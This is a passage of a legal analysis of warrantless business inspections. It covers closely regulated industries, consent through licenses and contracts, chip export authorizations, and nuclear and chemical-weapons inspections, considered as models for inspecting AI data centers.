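The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that challenges warrantless inspections, lists 18 industries and occupations that lower courts have treated as closely regulated, including day care, funeral homes, banks, insurance companies, dog breeders, taxidermists, seed producers, barbershops and convenience stores. The firm argues that courts have ignored the Supreme Court's repeated warnings that the exception is narrow.

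The list is good evidence of how far the exception has spread, but only half of the 18 decisions come from federal appeals courts. The rest come from state courts and federal trial courts, whose rulings apply less widely. Sixteen of the 18 predate the Supreme Court's 2015 warning in *Patel*, so the list mostly shows what courts did before it.

Courts kept extending the exception after the warning. The leading example comes from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Phillip Killgore ran a massage business in South El Monte, near Los Angeles, under a city permit with 16 conditions, one of which required him to allow two inspections a year. In August 2017 an undercover officer reported that someone there had offered him sex, and police searched the business with a criminal warrant. By Killgore's account, city officials then entered three times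 in February 2018 without a warrant or his consent and searched nonpublic areas for permit violations. The city later revoked his permit, and he sued.

The city won in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021), where Judge Owens wrote for a unanimous panel that massage businesses in California are closely regulated. The state had a licensing system more than 40 years old, had added a comprehensive statute in 2014, and let cities impose further rules. Owens noted that a long history is not required, since the scheme in *Burger* was less than five years old. Warrantless inspections were necessary because an owner could easily conceal unlicensed therapists, poor hygiene or prostitution if he knew inspectors were coming.

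Killgore argued that *Patel* ruled this out. Owens replied that hotels were a very different business and that the Supreme Court had long protected them under the Fourth Amendment. The distinction is unconvincing, because the cases he cited protect guests in their rooms, whereas *Patel* was about the owner's records. He had better support from other appeals courts, which had applied the exception to dump trucks, dealers in precious metals and gambling machines since *Patel*. In the precious metals case, the Sixth Circuit had expressly refused to read *Patel* as a general limit on the doctrine.

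The weakest part of *Killgore* may be its treatment of the third condition. The permit referred to two inspections a year, but the city had carried out more, and Owens read the number as a minimum. The city ordinance restricted inspections to regular business hours and to checking compliance with particular laws, but it did not cap the number of visits. The Supreme Court had found a similar fault in the Los Angeles ordinance. Yet the Court had upheld the mine law, which had no cap either, so lower courts have Supreme Court authority for both positions.

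Governments sometimes lose on the first step, which is showing that the industry is closely regulated. The Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that clinics that provide abortions are not closely regulated, and the Sixth Circuit held the same for municipal parking in 2021. Courts all apply the *Burger* test but disagree mostly about how much weight to give *Patel*'s language on danger and the narrowness of the exception.

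A government can also win on the first step and still lose the case. In *Super Smoke N' Save v. New York State Cannabis Control Board*, a state trial court in Albany stopped New York from enforcing rules that allowed unannounced, warrantless inspections of cannabis businesses. Daniel Woislaw (2025) writes in *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment* that the rules gave inspectors too much discretion. He works for the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that opposes such inspections, but he accepts that selling an intoxicating substance may be dangerous enough to justify an exception to the warrant requirement. New York's rules failed the third condition, a problem that a legislature or agency can usually fix by specifying what inspectors may check, when, and how often.

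Woislaw would prefer a much stricter rule. Warrantless inspection would be lawful only for businesses that were already subject to it in 1791, when the states ratified the Fourth Amendment, and for inherently dangerous businesses with no historical counterpart, such as munitions factories. He reasons that a legislature could otherwise remove a business's constitutional protection by regulating it more. The rule would be clearer than the present test, but it is hard to reconcile with *Burger*, since junkyards are not inherently dangerous and the Court did not ask what officials could search in 1791.

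### Lobster boats and continuous tracking

Courts developed the exception in cases about inspectors who visit a business, look around and leave. Two recent cases concern whether it also covers a business that must continuously send data to the government.

Since 2023 Maine has required lobster fishers with federal permits to carry a tracking device on their boats. The device records the boat's position once a minute while the boat is moving and once every six hours while it is docked, even when the owner is using it for something other than fishing. Maine adopted the rule to carry out an interstate plan for the fishery. Five people sued, and after a federal trial court dismissed the case, only Frank Thompson, a lobster fisherman, appealed.

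The First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, ruled for Maine in *Thompson v. Wilson* in November 2025. In the trial court, Maine had accepted that the tracking was a search, and the fishermen had accepted that lobster fishing was closely regulated. Frank Thompson tried to take back the fishermen's concession on appeal, but the court would not let him. The court therefore went straight to the three conditions, and it rejected his argument that a search that meets all three must still pass a separate test of reasonableness.

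The fisherman argued that *Patel* had made the second condition stricter, and that Maine therefore had to use the least intrusive method available, such as recording positions less often or tracking boats only while they fished for lobster in federal waters. The judge disagreed, holding that the government must show that it needs to search without a warrant, but that its method only has to serve its purpose reasonably well. The fisherman's alternatives were themselves warrantless searches, so he could not use them to show that Maine needed a warrant. On this reading, *Patel* did not impose the strict test that Scalia had feared.

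The third condition was harder to meet, because the device searches continuously while the boat is in the water. The judge reasoned that an automatic tracker gives officials no opportunity to single anyone out, and that it collects only time and position. A time limit would not have worked, since lobster fishers may haul their traps at almost any hour. She compared the rule to inspections of commercial trucks, which courts allow at night because smugglers could otherwise avoid inspection by driving after dark.

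Her point about discretion is persuasive, since officials cannot use a device that treats every boat alike to harass a particular owner. But a warrant also limits how long a search lasts, and that limit is very weak here. Truck inspectors, by contrast, may stop a driver at any hour but do not follow him for the whole journey.

In defending the rule, the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) explained that regulators needed a location reading every minute to tell fishing from travel and to estimate how many traps a boat had set. The data would help them assess lobster stocks, find gear to inspect, and give federal officials better information for protecting threatened species. State law keeps the data confidential, and officers could already board any boat at sea for a safety check without suspicion. The Conservation Law Foundation's *Court Rules That Tracking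 Lobster Vessels for Conservation and Sustainability is Legal* (2025) called the decision a major step toward a healthy, well-regulated fishery.

Critics worried that the First Circuit's reasoning would extend to other industries. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that *Burger* authorizes inspections, not surveillance, because it assumes a search with a beginning and an end. The Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warned that agencies could now impose constant GPS tracking on every industry courts have called closely regulated. That warning goes a little too far, because the First Circuit relied on facts about fishing, including the long tradition of boarding ships without a warrant. But most of its reasoning about automatic devices would also apply on land.

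The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on October 5, 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman who*, 2026), so Maine can continue to track about 1,200 lobster fishers. The refusal does not mean that the justices agree with the First Circuit's decision. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, threw out a federal tracking rule for charter fishing boats in 2023 because it found that Congress had not authorized the rule and that the agency had not justified it properly. That ruling therefore does not directly conflict with the First Circuit's.

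### Ride records in New York

The second case concerns New York City's Taxi and Limousine Commission, which requires ride companies to report the details of every trip each month. The city extended the rules in 2017 to cover the time and place of each drop-off, saying it wanted to measure how long drivers had been working and investigate complaints about dangerous driving. Wheely, a ride company that promises its customers privacy, sued. According to the Cato Institute's *Wheely v. City of New York*, which supports the company, Wheely had faced similar demands in Moscow.

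Bloomberg Law's *NYC Defeats Privacy Challenge to Ride-Share Trip-Reporting Rules* (2026) reported that Judge Colleen McMahon of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled for the city on April 10, 2026. The fullest account of her reasoning comes from an opponent, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). She found that the city regulated almost every aspect of the business, including ownership, background checks, vehicle inspections and contracts with drivers, and that hired cars posed real risks to the public. The reporting rules also limited officials' discretion by fixing in advance what each company had to send and when.

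McMahon gave a second reason that did not depend on the exception. She considered it sufficient precompliance review that a company could challenge the rules in state court without facing penalties in the meantime. The Chamber replied that such review is meant to let a business contest a particular demand, but this rule requires everything from everyone, which leaves a judge nothing specific to review. It also called the argument circular, because the state lawsuit would fail merely because it existed. The Chamber seems right, at least about a standing duty to report. A right to challenge the whole rule is not a substitute for a hearing on whether one demand is too broad or is meant to harass.

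One of the Chamber's two main arguments about the exception was that an industry should qualify only after something like centuries of close supervision, except perhaps in urgent cases such as guns. This overstates the requirement. The Supreme Court rejected an age test in *Dewey*, and the scheme it accepted in *Burger* was only a few years old.

The Chamber's other, stronger argument was that counting regulations creates a "death spiral," in which each new rule lowers a business's expectation of privacy and so makes the next search easier to justify. Under *Patel*, rules that apply to businesses generally don't count, which guards against this problem, but the Chamber pointed out that McMahon's list included some rules of this kind. For instance, New York also fingerprints people who service burglar alarms, and it sets a minimum wage for nearly everyone.

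The Chamber also doubted that the city needed the data. The city could ask for the length of each trip without asking where the passenger got out. Companies have until the end of the following month to report, so the records would arrive too late to help much with a new complaint. A subpoena for the particular trip would be faster. Under the First Circuit's approach in the lobster case, though, the city would have to show only that a warrant system would not work and that its own method, even if not the least intrusive, reasonably served its aims.

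Wheely appealed to the Second Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Wheely USA Inc v New York* (2026) listed the case as pending after the Chamber filed its brief in July. The appeal raises the question of whether *Patel* made it harder to classify an industry as closely regulated, which the First Circuit left open because of the fishermen's concession. The Second Circuit could avoid that question by accepting McMahon's view that the chance to sue in state court is enough.

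## Consent to inspection through licenses, permits and contracts

An inspector who has the owner's permission doesn't need a warrant or an exception to the warrant rule. Governments often try to get permission in advance by writing it into a license, a contract or the terms of a subsidy. Courts don't always enforce such terms. If they did, a legislature could open every data center to inspectors just by requiring data centers to hold a license.

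### Four forms of consent

In search law, consent means voluntary permission. In *Schneckloth v. Bustamonte* (1973), a case about a police search of a car, the Supreme Court held that judges decide whether permission was voluntary by looking at all the circumstances. Officials do not have to prove that the person knew he could refuse. But someone who gives way only because an official claims a legal right to enter has not consented. Permission covers only what the person agreed to, so a company that lets inspectors walk the server floor has not agreed to let them copy its logs.

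A business can consent in four main ways, which differ mostly in what a refusal costs.

| Form of consent | When the business gives it | What it loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| At the door | When inspectors arrive | Usually nothing, though the agency may return with a warrant |
| In a license | When it applies or renews | The license, and often the right to operate at all |
| In a government contract or lease | When it signs | The contract, or the use of the land |
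| As the price of an export license or subsidy | When it applies | The controlled goods, or the money |

In older cases, the Supreme Court accepted consent given in return for government business or money. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let the government inspect his accounts. The Court held that he had voluntarily given up his privacy in the records for those contracts, though it later vacated the judgment on other grounds. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Court let New York end a mother's welfare payments because she refused to let a caseworker visit her home. It did not regard the visit as a search, and it stressed that she lost the payments by refusing but committed no crime.

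### The argument that a license implies consent

Licenses are a harder case because a business that needs one usually can't operate without it. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kansas and nearby states, considered the strongest form of license consent. Under the Kansas law at issue, accepting a kennel license "shall conclusively be deemed" to be consent to inspection. The reasoning is that nobody has to open a kennel, and an owner who applies for a license can read its terms and gets something valuable in return, so he has little ground to complain about an inspection.

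*Biswell*, the gun dealer case, gives this argument some support, because the Supreme Court observed that a dealer who accepts a federal license knows inspectors will examine his records and stock. But the Court was explaining why dealers in a closely regulated industry expect little privacy, and it did not hold that every license creates consent. If it had, governments could add a consent clause to any license and would hardly need the exception for closely regulated industries. Los Angeles, for example, licensed every business in the city and could have added the clause to every license.

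The main objection is that such a clause is an unconstitutional condition, meaning that the government unlawfully requires people to give up a constitutional right in return for a license or benefit. The doctrine can't forbid every such exchange, since the Navy contractor and the New York mother both had to choose between a benefit and their privacy. Courts have no simple test for deciding which exchanges are fair.

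### The Kansas kennel case

Scott Johnson trains bird dogs for their owners at Covey Find Kennel, on the Kansas homestead where he and his wife, Harlene Hoyt, live. Kansas requires a license for anyone, except a licensed veterinarian, who is paid to board or train four or more dogs or cats in a week, and running a kennel without one is a misdemeanor. Since 2018 the law has forbidden inspectors to give notice of routine visits. If nobody opens the premises within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival, the state charges the owner $200. An owner who refused inspection outright could lose the license.

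The couple sued in 2022, arguing that the inspections violated the Fourth Amendment and that the consent clause was an unconstitutional condition. They also argued that the 30-minute rule restricted their right to travel, because they could not both go far from home without risking the fee. The trial court dismissed the whole case.

The Tenth Circuit affirmed only the dismissal of the travel claim. Any owner who leaves a business unattended may miss customers or deliveries, and Johnson could have named any capable adult to meet the inspector but chose to name only Hoyt. This part of the decision helps a government that wants data centers to keep a qualified escort on call, since a large company could provide one far more easily than a couple with a kennel.

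The judges sent the other two claims back to the trial court. On the facts alleged, kennels did not appear to be closely regulated. Only nine states seemed to allow unannounced, warrantless routine inspections of boarding or training kennels, whereas the Supreme Court had cited 38 state laws in the junkyard case, *Burger*. Kansas also had to show from experience that it could not enforce its rules with warrants. The judges doubted that Kansas could show this, because serious neglect would still be visible in the dogs by the time inspectors got a warrant.

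The court gave the consent clause little separate analysis. Kansas had defended the clause only by arguing that the inspections did not violate the Fourth Amendment, so when the court revived the Fourth Amendment claim, it had to revive the challenge to the clause as well.

Judge Kathryn Vratil of the federal trial court in Kansas held a trial in May 2025 and ruled for the couple on both claims on June 11. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2025), available from the Animal Legal & Historical Center, she found that kennels are not closely regulated and that Kansas would have lost even if they were. The state had been able to seek administrative warrants since 2012 but had never used one for a routine inspection. Kansas officials can get a search warrant in 15 minutes or less, and owners already had 30 minutes before the fee applied, which weakened the state's argument that inspectors needed surprise.

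Kansas replied that it had never needed a warrant because no kennel had refused an inspection. The parties agreed that no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018. That is weak evidence of willing consent, because refusing was a crime and an owner could also lose the license for it.

Vratil reasoned in a few sentences that because the warrantless inspections were unconstitutional, Kansas could not require owners to agree to them in order to renew a license. This goes too far as a general rule, because people can validly consent to searches that would otherwise be unlawful. It would also void license consent in the only cases where a government needs it. Her conclusion is more convincing for a license that someone needs to practice a trade than for a contract or subsidy that a company can do without.

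Her injunction stops Kansas from carrying out surprise, routine, warrantless inspections of boarding and training kennels, from penalizing owners who refuse them, and from requiring consent to them at renewal. The state may still inspect after a complaint, with an administrative warrant, or with an owner's "knowing, intelligent and voluntary consent." The parties agreed on the injunction's terms, and this consent standard is stricter than the one in *Schneckloth*. Neither this decision nor the appeal binds courts in Texas, where the Abilene campus is.

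Kansas may still inspect a kennel before issuing its first license, a requirement the couple had not challenged. A government could also require a data center to pass an inspection before it opens, and that would probably be easier to defend than an open-ended right to inspect it afterward. Colorado and Iowa license boarding kennels, but their inspectors need either the owner's permission or an administrative warrant. A similar data center law would avoid the dispute over forced consent and still give judges a statute to base a warrant on.

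### Cedar Point and the right to exclude

Johnson and Hoyt also cited a property case, the Supreme Court's *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021). A California regulation let union organizers enter an agricultural employer's property for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that this was a taking, because the state had given outsiders a right to enter and so deprived the owners of their right to keep people out. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

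This objection is separate from the Fourth Amendment. A warrant makes a search reasonable, but it would not by itself defeat a claim that the government had taken a right of access and owed the owner money. According to the law firm Seyfarth, Justice Stephen Breyer raised the concern in his dissent that governments might have to pay to inspect a food-packing plant if every compulsory entry were a taking.

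Chief Justice John Roberts answered that the government may require health and safety inspections as a condition of permits and licenses, as the legal journalist Amy Howe reported in *Court holds that regulation guaranteeing union access*. The law firm Snell & Wilmer lists three exceptions in his majority opinion:

- Isolated physical invasions, which courts treat as ordinary trespasses.
- Entry that is consistent with long-standing limits on property rights, such as traditional privileges to enter private land.
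- Access that an owner must grant as a "condition of receiving certain benefits."

The benefits exception applies only if the condition is connected to the benefit and roughly proportionate to the effects of what the owner wants to do. The majority thought ordinary health and safety inspections would easily qualify. California's regulation did not, because letting organizers in was unrelated to any benefit the farms received or any risk they posed. Sachs (2022), in *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, reads the decision as allowing the government to require access either in return for a benefit or to avoid a risk to the public, provided it has a legitimate regulatory purpose.

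The Kansas couple's property argument failed. The Tenth Circuit thought the comparison with *Cedar Point* was flawed because the couple could still keep out everyone except government inspectors, and it noted that they had not brought a takings claim.

An annual chip count under a data center license would probably not be a taking either. A company could object that counting chips has nothing to do with health or safety, but the reasoning extends to other risks to the public. Permanent equipment, such as sensors and network taps that stay in the building after the inspectors leave, is more likely to be a taking. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that New York had taken property by making landlords accept cable television equipment, even though the equipment occupied very little space. A government that wanted permanent monitors would have to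 tie them closely to a license or compensate the data center's owner.

### Public land, contracts, permits and tax relief

Governments already provide data centers with many things they could make conditional on inspection. Land is the simplest, because landlords commonly reserve a right to enter, and a company that dislikes the terms of a federal lease can build on private land instead. The government would also need to require the operator to put the same inspection terms in its contracts with tenants, so that the terms bind them too.

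A federal agency that buys computing could similarly ask to inspect the machines that do its work. Proposed purchasing rules on semiconductors rely on paperwork instead. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), contractors would have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into their supply chains, certify that their offers do not include chips from certain foreign-linked companies, and disclose any such chips they know of. They would also have to notify the agency of some problems within 72 hours. A contract could add a right of entry, but *Zap* supports access only to records related to the contract, so it would be a poor basis for inspecting a data hall that serves other customers.

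Building permits have the opposite problem. Nearly every site needs one, but the permit relates to only some of what inspectors want to see. A city can use a permit to justify checking wiring, cooling and fire safety, but it would struggle to justify examining a training run. A grid connection is a better basis for checking electricity use, because a very large customer affects everyone else on the network, and the terms of connection could require accurate meters that officials may inspect. But a company that can't get a building permit or a grid connection may be unable to open, so its consent is not much more voluntary than the kennel owner's.

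Tax relief might be the best basis for inspections that count chips. A state that exempts servers from sales tax has a reason to check that the servers exist, and reading serial numbers is a proportionate way to do it. A company that objects can decline the exemption and pay the tax. When a benefit is easier to give up, there is a stronger case that consent is voluntary, but a company with something to hide can also avoid inspection more easily. Federal land and contracts have the same drawback.

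### Chip export authorizations

Chips, unlike tax breaks, are essential to a data center. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, used this dependence to obtain consent to inspections abroad. It created a Data Center Validated End User program that let approved foreign data centers receive controlled chips as trusted customers. Under the rule, published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), agencies were to consider whether an applicant had agreed to on-site compliance reviews by US officials. BIS could also make these reviews a condition of approval.

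Twice a year, an approved data center had to report its inventory, when the equipment arrived and who received it, how it used its computing power, and who its customers were. Officials could review the supporting records on site. The applicant's national government also had to give the United States assurances about safe and secure use of the technology. These assurances matter because a company's permission does not by itself entitle US officials to conduct inspections in another country.

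The agencies could enforce these terms by withdrawing a company's status. They have used that power in the older, general validated end-user program, removing the Chinese operations of Intel, Samsung and SK hynix (Federal Register, 2025), though these companies are chipmakers rather than data center operators.

It is unclear whether any of the data center program survives. In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added universal and national versions of validated end-user status. The universal version let a company build data centers across most of the world under a single authorization, within geographic limits, according to the notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. A new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion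 Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

In an investor newsletter article, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, Gayed (2026) writes that the new rule removed the data center program from the regulations. Elsewhere he refers only to the program's caps. The original program also predates the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing that rule would not necessarily end the program. If the whole program is gone, the inventory and reporting duties that Avellar and Grunewald describe are gone too.

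The November rule also deals with Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries because they can't import them. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not subject to export controls. According to BIS (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on the chips.

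Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure based on a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already above this threshold have 90 days to get a license or they may "face future export restrictions."

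The rule relies mainly on licenses, and BIS could make on-site review a condition of granting one, as it did for validated end users. To check compliance, inspectors would need customer records and usage logs as well as a chip count, because whether a data center exceeds the threshold depends on who its customers are and how much computing they use.

BIS has also set conditions that do not involve visiting a data center. The November rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts shipments to qualifying US-headquartered companies if the supplier reports them. The first monthly report is due on December 1, 2026, according to Gayed. An earlier rule, from January 2026, allowed case-by-case review of sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. According to the Federal Register, the recipient had to demonstrate adequate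 security procedures, and an independent tester in the United States had to verify the chips' performance. Testing chips before export is simpler than gaining access to a Chinese data center, but it can't show what happens to them afterward.

Export authorizations give the US government little power over the Abilene campus. Oracle does not need an export license to install chips in Texas, so BIS cannot block the installation by withholding one. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI could also all invoke the Fourth Amendment in the United States, whereas foreign companies have little or no Fourth Amendment protection for property outside the country. Congress could create a domestic license for large data centers, but if accepting the license counted as consent to warrantless inspection, the companies could raise the same objection that succeeded in Kansas.

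## Nuclear and chemical inspections of private sites

Nuclear power plant owners accept closer inspection than almost any other American business owners. Federal inspectors have offices inside the plant and can move around it much as its employees do, without notice or a warrant. Foreign inspectors also visit private nuclear and chemical sites in the United States to check that the country is complying with its treaties, but owners can usually make the government get a warrant first.

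### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants. Section 161(o) of the Atomic Energy Act gives it broad power to require records and inspect licensed activities, and the NRC sets the details by regulation. In mid-1978 it began stationing resident inspectors at selected reactors and fuel plants. It also proposed a rule that would require owners to give these inspectors free office space and immediate access to the site.

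*Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70* (Davis, 1979) summarizes the 26 comments on the proposal to require companies to give NRC inspectors rent-free office space and access to their sites. Davis, the acting head of the NRC's inspection office, wrote it for the agency's commissioners. The companies seem to have objected more to providing the office space than to granting access. Sixteen commenters thought the required space was excessive and ten objected to providing it rent-free, while eight raised concerns about access. General Atomics compared providing the free office to quartering troops.

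Florida Power & Light argued that the access rule violated the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court had decided *Barlow's*, the workplace safety case, two weeks after the NRC published its proposal, which gave the objection new support. Davis replied that license holders had consented in advance to lawful inspections. He added that *Barlow's* did not apply, because the Court had recognized an exception for "pervasively regulated businesses."

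His argument from consent has the same weakness as the Kansas kennel law, since nobody can run a reactor without a license. The argument from regulation is much stronger. In *Dewey*, the mining case, the Supreme Court gave nuclear power as an example of an industry the exception should cover. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nebraska and nearby states, treated nuclear power as closely regulated in *Rushton v. Nebraska Public Power District* (1988), when it upheld random drug and alcohol testing of workers at a nuclear plant. Neither case concerned an NRC inspector seeking entry, but a court seems very unlikely to classify the industry differently.

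The access rule is now in section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). A plant must give its resident inspectors, and other inspectors whom the NRC has identified as likely to visit, "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees." Inspectors must still identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. According to Davis, the companies suggested the comparison with employees. A similar rule in the Code covers plants that handle nuclear fuel.

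Reactor owners must also ensure that an inspector's arrival and presence "is not announced or otherwise communicated" by staff or contractors to others at the site, unless the inspector asks for it. CustomsMobile, which checked the regulation for updates in February 2026, shows the same wording. At any large site, a guard at the gate can undermine a surprise inspection by phoning ahead, and the clause forbids this. A data center inspector who signs in at a security desk would face the same problem.

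Even the meaning of "immediate" access can be disputed. NRC guidance quotes what appears to be a plant owner's view that it might have to call in an escort outside normal hours, and that this minor delay would not break the rule.

Giving inspectors the same access as employees works well at a nuclear plant because one company usually runs the whole site. At a shared site like the Abilene data center campus, a rule copied from the NRC would have to give inspectors the same access as each company's own staff.

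### Whether a treaty can override the Fourth Amendment

NRC inspectors work for the federal government and enforce federal licenses. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention work for an international body, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They routinely inspect chemical plants that member states have declared. Any member state can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another member's territory, even an undeclared one.

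In the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the treaty, American lawyers began to ask whether the United States could keep such a promise. In *Arms Control Inspection*, Koplow concluded in 1988 that some kinds of arms control inspection would be lawful in the United States, others would need a warrant, and a few could not take place at all. In *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution*, Carnahan estimated that perhaps 50,000 American sites might reasonably face a challenge inspection.

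The simplest solution would have been for the treaty itself to authorize entry without a warrant. Treaties can expand federal power in some ways. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court let Congress protect migratory birds under a treaty with Britain, although lower courts had struck down an earlier bird law that had no treaty behind it. But that case was about the division of power between Congress and the states, whereas an owner who refuses a search is asserting an individual right.

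Under an agreement with Britain, the US military tried a civilian by court-martial, without a jury, for killing her husband, an American serviceman stationed there. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court held that the trial violated her constitutional rights, and Justice Hugo Black's lead opinion rejected the idea that an international agreement could free the government from the Constitution's limits. Carnahan read *Reid* and the cases that followed it as settling that question, and the same view appears in the main American summary of foreign relations law.

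Some lawyers still thought there might be a foreign affairs exception to the Fourth Amendment, based on cases that allowed warrantless wiretaps for intelligence purposes. Presidents have claimed such a power. Rotunda (2017), a critic of the treaty's searches, quotes Gorelick, a Clinton administration official who asserted "inherent authority to conduct warrantless searches for foreign intelligence purposes." Carnahan replied that the wiretap cases usually depend on the idea that foreign governments and their agents lack constitutional rights, which an American chemical company does have.

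Carnahan argued that the Fourth Amendment should not apply to a search by an international body because it restricts only the US government. He relied on cases in which American courts accepted evidence from searches by foreign police, even when American agents had supplied the tip or stood by during the search. On this theory, an international inspection would raise a constitutional issue only if US officials had instigated it or turned it into a federal search of their own.

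According to Carnahan, Koplow's position was that US officials who accompanied or helped foreign inspectors would put those inspectors "precisely in the shoes of United States officials." Koplow's view is more convincing. The foreign police in Carnahan's cases were mostly searching in their own countries under their own laws, while an OPCW inspector at a plant in Ohio would have federal escorts, and a federal statute would require the owner to admit the team. Carnahan himself recommended a warrant procedure to remove any remaining doubt.

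The exception for closely regulated industries was another possible justification for inspections. Carnahan reports that Edward Tanzman and another commentator, Connolly, disagreed about whether the chemical industry qualified. Even if it did, the exception could not justify most challenge inspections, because a challenge can name any building, including one unrelated to chemicals.

### Why Congress chose warrants

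In testimony to a Senate subcommittee, published as the Office of Legal Counsel's *Fourth Amendment Issues Raised by Chemical Weapons Inspection Regime* (1996), a Justice Department official said that, except in emergencies, inspectors would need the owner's consent, an administrative warrant or a criminal warrant. The Clinton administration was therefore not asking for a general power to enter without a warrant. The official expected most owners to consent because the chemical industry strongly supported the treaty, so a warrant requirement would be a small burden on the government.

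The treaty also allows for warrants. A country facing a challenge inspection must allow the greatest possible access "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights and searches. The Office of Legal Counsel read this to mean that the United States would still be complying with the treaty if a judge refused a warrant and the inspection could not go ahead.

Hersey and Ventura (1998), in *Challenging Challenge Inspections*, thought this would be politically disastrous. If Iran refused an inspection to protect a factory owner's rights, they wrote, the United States would assume Iran was hiding something, and other countries would draw the same conclusion about an American refusal. The Justice Department was probably right about the text of the treaty, but Hersey and Ventura were right that even a lawful refusal would make other countries suspicious.

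Lawyers also disagreed about the remedy for an unlawful search. Barry Kellman and Tanzman, who supported the treaty, proposed letting victims sue the government for damages, according to Rotunda. Hersey and Ventura argued that only an injunction, a court order stopping the search, would be adequate. An early version of the implementing bill barred judges from issuing such injunctions, and Hersey and Ventura considered that bar unconstitutional. The act Congress passed lets people sue the United States for damages over wrongful acts by inspectors.

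Another objection was that foreigners would exercise federal power. *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional*, testimony published by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal group, argued that American officials had to review each inspection request against Fourth Amendment standards. It also relied on the Appointments Clause, which governs how the federal government chooses its officers.

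The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 on the condition that the government obtain a warrant if an owner refused consent to an inspection. A routine inspection would require an administrative warrant, and a challenge inspection would require a criminal warrant. Congress wrote the same rule into the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act the following year.

### How a chemical inspection works

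The 1998 act is now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*. BIS, the export control agency, hosts the inspections of private companies. Under the act and BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a routine inspection goes as follows:

1. The OPCW tells the US National Authority, the government's point of contact for the treaty, which site it has chosen and why.
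2. The National Authority sends written notice to the owner and the operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The regulations still have it do this by fax.
3. BIS asks the company for consent. The company has four hours to answer and can refuse "for any reason or no reason."
4. If the company does not consent, the government applies to a federal judge for an administrative warrant. The company normally takes no part in the hearing.
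5. The inspectors arrive with a team of US officials, show their credentials and get a briefing from the company of up to three hours before the inspection starts.

The warrant application follows the neutral-plan approach that the Supreme Court accepted in *Barlow's*. The government has to show that the site must report its chemicals and is subject to routine inspection, that the OPCW followed the treaty's selection procedure, and that the visit would not exceed the yearly limits. It also has to list the areas and documents to search. If the application covers all these points, the judge must issue the warrant promptly. For Schedule 3, the lowest-risk of the treaty's three lists of chemicals, the OPCW picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site.

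Congress also controlled who may enter a site. The National Authority must approve every inspection, which partly answers the objection about foreigners using federal power. Under the U.S. Code, an FBI agent must accompany each team, but employees of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and OSHA, the workplace safety agency, may not. Presumably Congress wanted someone to watch the foreign inspectors, and did not want companies to fear that admitting them would lead to a fine over waste disposal or workplace safety. A similar rule in a data center law could make companies more willing to consent.

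Inspectors can examine equipment and records that bear on compliance. They cannot examine financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. Another part of the US Code prohibits sending samples taken in the United States to a foreign laboratory. Many sites also have a facility agreement, negotiated between the US government and the OPCW, that lists what inspectors may and may not see. The agreement cannot take away the owner's right to refuse consent.

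The act also makes it unlawful to willfully refuse entry for an authorized inspection. The civil penalty is up to $25,000, with each day counting as a new violation, and a knowing refusal can bring up to a year in prison. The best reading is that a company can refuse consent without penalty but breaks the law if it keeps inspectors out once they have a warrant. This reading reconciles the penalties with the right to withhold consent for no reason at all, and with *See*, which protects an owner who insists on a warrant.

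### Whether a warrant arrives in time

The treaty's deadlines depend on the kind of site. The table uses BIS's regulations on routine inspections and BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*.

| Inspection | Minimum notice to the US government | Longest visit | Warrant if the owner refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, Schedule 1 (highest risk) | 24 hours before inspectors reach the United States | Set by facility agreement | Administrative |
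| Routine, Schedule 2 | 48 hours before they reach the plant | 96 hours | Administrative |
| Routine, Schedule 3 and some other organic chemicals | 120 hours before they reach the plant | 24 hours | Administrative |
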